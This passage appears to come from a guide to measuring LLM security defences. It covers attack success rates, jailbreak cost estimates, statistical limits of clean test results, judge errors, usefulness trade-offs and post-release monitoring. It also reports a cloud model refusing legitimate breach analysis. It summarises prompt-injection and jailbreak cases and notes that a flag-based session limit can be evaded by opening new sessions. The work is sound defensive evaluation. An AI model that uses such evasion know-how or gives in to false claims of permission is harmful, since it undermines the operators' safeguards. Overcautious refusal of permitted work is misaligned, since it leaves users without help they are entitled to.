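Average rates hid large differences between scenarios. In a larger follow-up test, Opus revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 trials and Gemini in 3, but Gemini accepted forged review scores in 26 of 60 trials and Opus in none. In another test, adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the main task over later additions stopped every forged-score attack but had no effect on password leaks. The average could therefore improve while one serious failure stayed just as common.

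The attackers in this benchmark were language models, which sometimes refuse to attack, and the defenders had no real tools. Skilled people attacking a working agent might succeed more often.

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

If every defence eventually breaks, it may still be worth having if breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. A plain attack success rate can't show this, because a success after one attempt counts the same as a success after a thousand. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit to attacks that take more steps. *TRACE* uses the average cost per success:

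cost per success = average spending per target / attack success rate

If an attacker spends $2 on each harmful request and 4% of them succeed, each success costs $50.

Defences can raise this cost considerably. Chen and colleagues found that SecPO training increased the average cost of a successful attack on Qwen3.6-27B from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages exclude money spent on failed attacks, so the true increase was probably larger. Davies (2025), who leads a team that attacks models for the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time some models resisted attack rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar 40-fold difference between two models. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported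 that the team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

Whether a higher cost deters attackers depends on what the attack is worth to them and what alternatives they have. Nobody is likely to spend $35 on a rude verse about the mayor, but a café owner might spend it on a prompt injection that brings in customers all summer. Attackers can also share a jailbreak once someone has found it, or use a weaker model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that finding a jailbreak that worked on most requests in a dangerous subject cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

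Evidence from real attackers suggests that many don't need elaborate methods. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a security report from August 2026, examines prompt logs that hackers exposed by mistake. The researchers found no sophisticated evasion techniques. Often the hackers just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When a model refused one hacker's request, the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

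The logs may overrepresent careless hackers, since careful ones are less likely to expose their files. They also concern a subject that is unusually difficult for models to judge. A Talos researcher told Axios in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models also have to help people who look for security flaws professionally, and that either group can make the same request. Still, the logs are a good reason to include simple attacks in every test, because a defence that fails against an unsupported claim of permission hardly makes attacks more difficult.

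### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 300 attempts produce no successful attack. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that is about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%. The general formula for n attempts without a success is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, more than many public tests contain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 prompts in StrongReject 73% of the time.

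A published rate of 0% means little without the number of attempts, since it may have been rounded. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared safety results from several AI companies and found that their totals counted different things. One total counted repeated runs of a single task, while another counted tasks that the model could try 30 times each.

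The judge can also miss successful attacks. The automated judge used by Timm and colleagues missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample. With such a judge, 300 apparently clean attempts support an upper limit on the success rate of about 1.3% instead of 1%. Judges can also count failed attacks as successes. In a small study, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), a simple judge made Llama-3.1-8B look more than twice as easy to jailbreak as Llama-3-8B, but the gap almost disappeared with a better judge. The simple judge had counted many refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

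A low attack success rate may not reflect safety. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* that a model can fail to produce harmful content because it didn't understand a disguised request. A more capable model might understand the same request and comply.

The 3/n rule is unreliable when an attacker learns between attempts. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but each refusal can help the attacker choose a better prompt. In the history experiment by Jain and colleagues, none of 36 trials succeeded without access to earlier attempts, so the rule gives an upper bound of 8% on the success rate. With that access, 36% of trials succeeded.

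Evaluators can apply the rule by counting attackers instead of attempts. If 30 testers work independently, each with the full budget, and none succeeds, the upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed with the same budget is about 10%. The bound is the same even if the testers sent 100,000 prompts in total. It doesn't cover more skilled attackers or techniques invented later.

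### A joint scorecard

The hybrid defence that refused most misspelled questions shows why the developer needs to measure usefulness in the same test as attack success.

A scorecard for the tourist office could cover three kinds of input. Clean inputs are ordinary questions. Perturbed inputs are the same questions with typing errors or different wording. Hostile inputs include harmful requests and honest questions that someone else has interfered with, such as a question about a café whose web page contains hidden instructions. The numbers in the table are invented.

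| Measure | Clean | Perturbed | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed within the budget | – | – | 4% |
| Honest questions that get a wrong answer | 4.9% | 6% | 11% |
| Honest questions answered (coverage) | 67% | 60% | 48% |
| Legitimate requests refused as harmful | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | 4 s | 5 s | 12 s |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | $3 | $4 | $11 |

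On clean inputs, 7.3% of delivered answers are wrong, the same share as at the earlier threshold of 0.78. On hostile inputs, 23% (11/48) are wrong. The assistant answers fewer questions under attack, but the reduction is too small to offset its extra mistakes.

Many security tests don't count wrong answers to hostile inputs, even though an attack can produce a false answer that passes the confidence threshold. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) tested attacks that mislead a model by adding true information. The attacks produced high-confidence wrong answers to 75.6% of the questions that a DeepSeek-R1 model had originally answered correctly, and 67.2% for a Qwen2.5 model.

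Delay and cost depend on the test conditions. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found that the number of model calls per prompt stayed stable across sets of tests, while the number of tokens changed by a factor of two or three. Delay in seconds also depends on the hardware. Recording the number of calls makes it easier to compare results from different tests.

### Costs to legitimate users

A false refusal can do damage. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, when the AI company Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the company's response.

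Defences can also make a system worse without refusing anything. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The study collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players and sent harmless prompts to the defended chatbots. A long safety instruction in the system prompt made the answers to harmless prompts noticeably shorter and changed their content. If a visitor asks for ideas for a day out and gets two instead of six, the false refusal rate stays the same. Shorter answers aren't always worse, so staff could compare answers from the defended and undefended systems without knowing which is which.

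The choice of harmless prompts also mattered a lot. Most of the defences seemed to reduce usefulness much more on 60 prompts that resembled attacks than on 1,000 general ones. The tourist office should therefore take most of its test questions from its own visitors.

To choose between defences, Pfister and colleagues combine protection and usefulness into one score:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

A defence can be scored as (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q is the share of attackers who fail, R is the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block, and λ is the weight on usefulness. Suppose defence A stops 90% of attackers and lets 95% of legitimate sessions finish, while defence B stops 98% and lets 80% finish. A scores higher when λ = 0.5 (0.925 to 0.89), but B scores higher when λ = 0.2 (0.944 to 0.91). The developer should choose λ before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick a value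 that favours a preferred design.

### What to watch after release

Test results apply to one version of a system, and a new version can be better in one area and worse in another. Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that worked on most biological requests to Grok 4.3, but none that did so for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, they found about as many such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

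Staff can track ordinary mistakes by checking a random sample of answers. If the expected error rate is 7.3%, a sample of 200 should contain about 15 wrong answers. Chance alone would produce more than 22 only about 2% of the time, so a count above 22 is a good reason to investigate.

Random samples rarely reveal attacks. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including any of them. Repeated flags from one user, bursts of similar questions, sudden changes in confidence and unusual use of tools are more informative. The office should therefore log what the assistant does as well as what it writes, and give people an easy way to report problems.

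The system can respond to some of these signs automatically. Pfister and colleagues found that ending a session after three flags would have stopped 75% of the attacks that the separate checks missed. This limit also locks out some innocent users, so the developer should test it on legitimate sessions. An attacker can get around the limit by opening a new session, unless the system also counts flags per account.

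The right response depends on what has changed:

| What staff notice | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More answers are wrong, but confident answers are still right more often than doubtful ones | Visitors ask different questions | Set a new threshold using recent questions |
| Confident answers are no more accurate than doubtful ones | The estimate doesn't suit the new model or subject | Retrain or replace the estimate, and use the fallback more often until then |
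| The same wrong fact keeps appearing | A source is wrong, or someone has altered it | Correct the source and check who edited it |
| A new kind of attack gets through | The filter and the model haven't learned to recognise it | Block it narrowly, then retrain on many variations |
| The system refuses more harmless requests | The filter is too strict for current visitors | Adjust its threshold and test for missed attacks |

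When retraining, the developer should again keep some families of attack back for testing, or the saved attacks become another fixed list.
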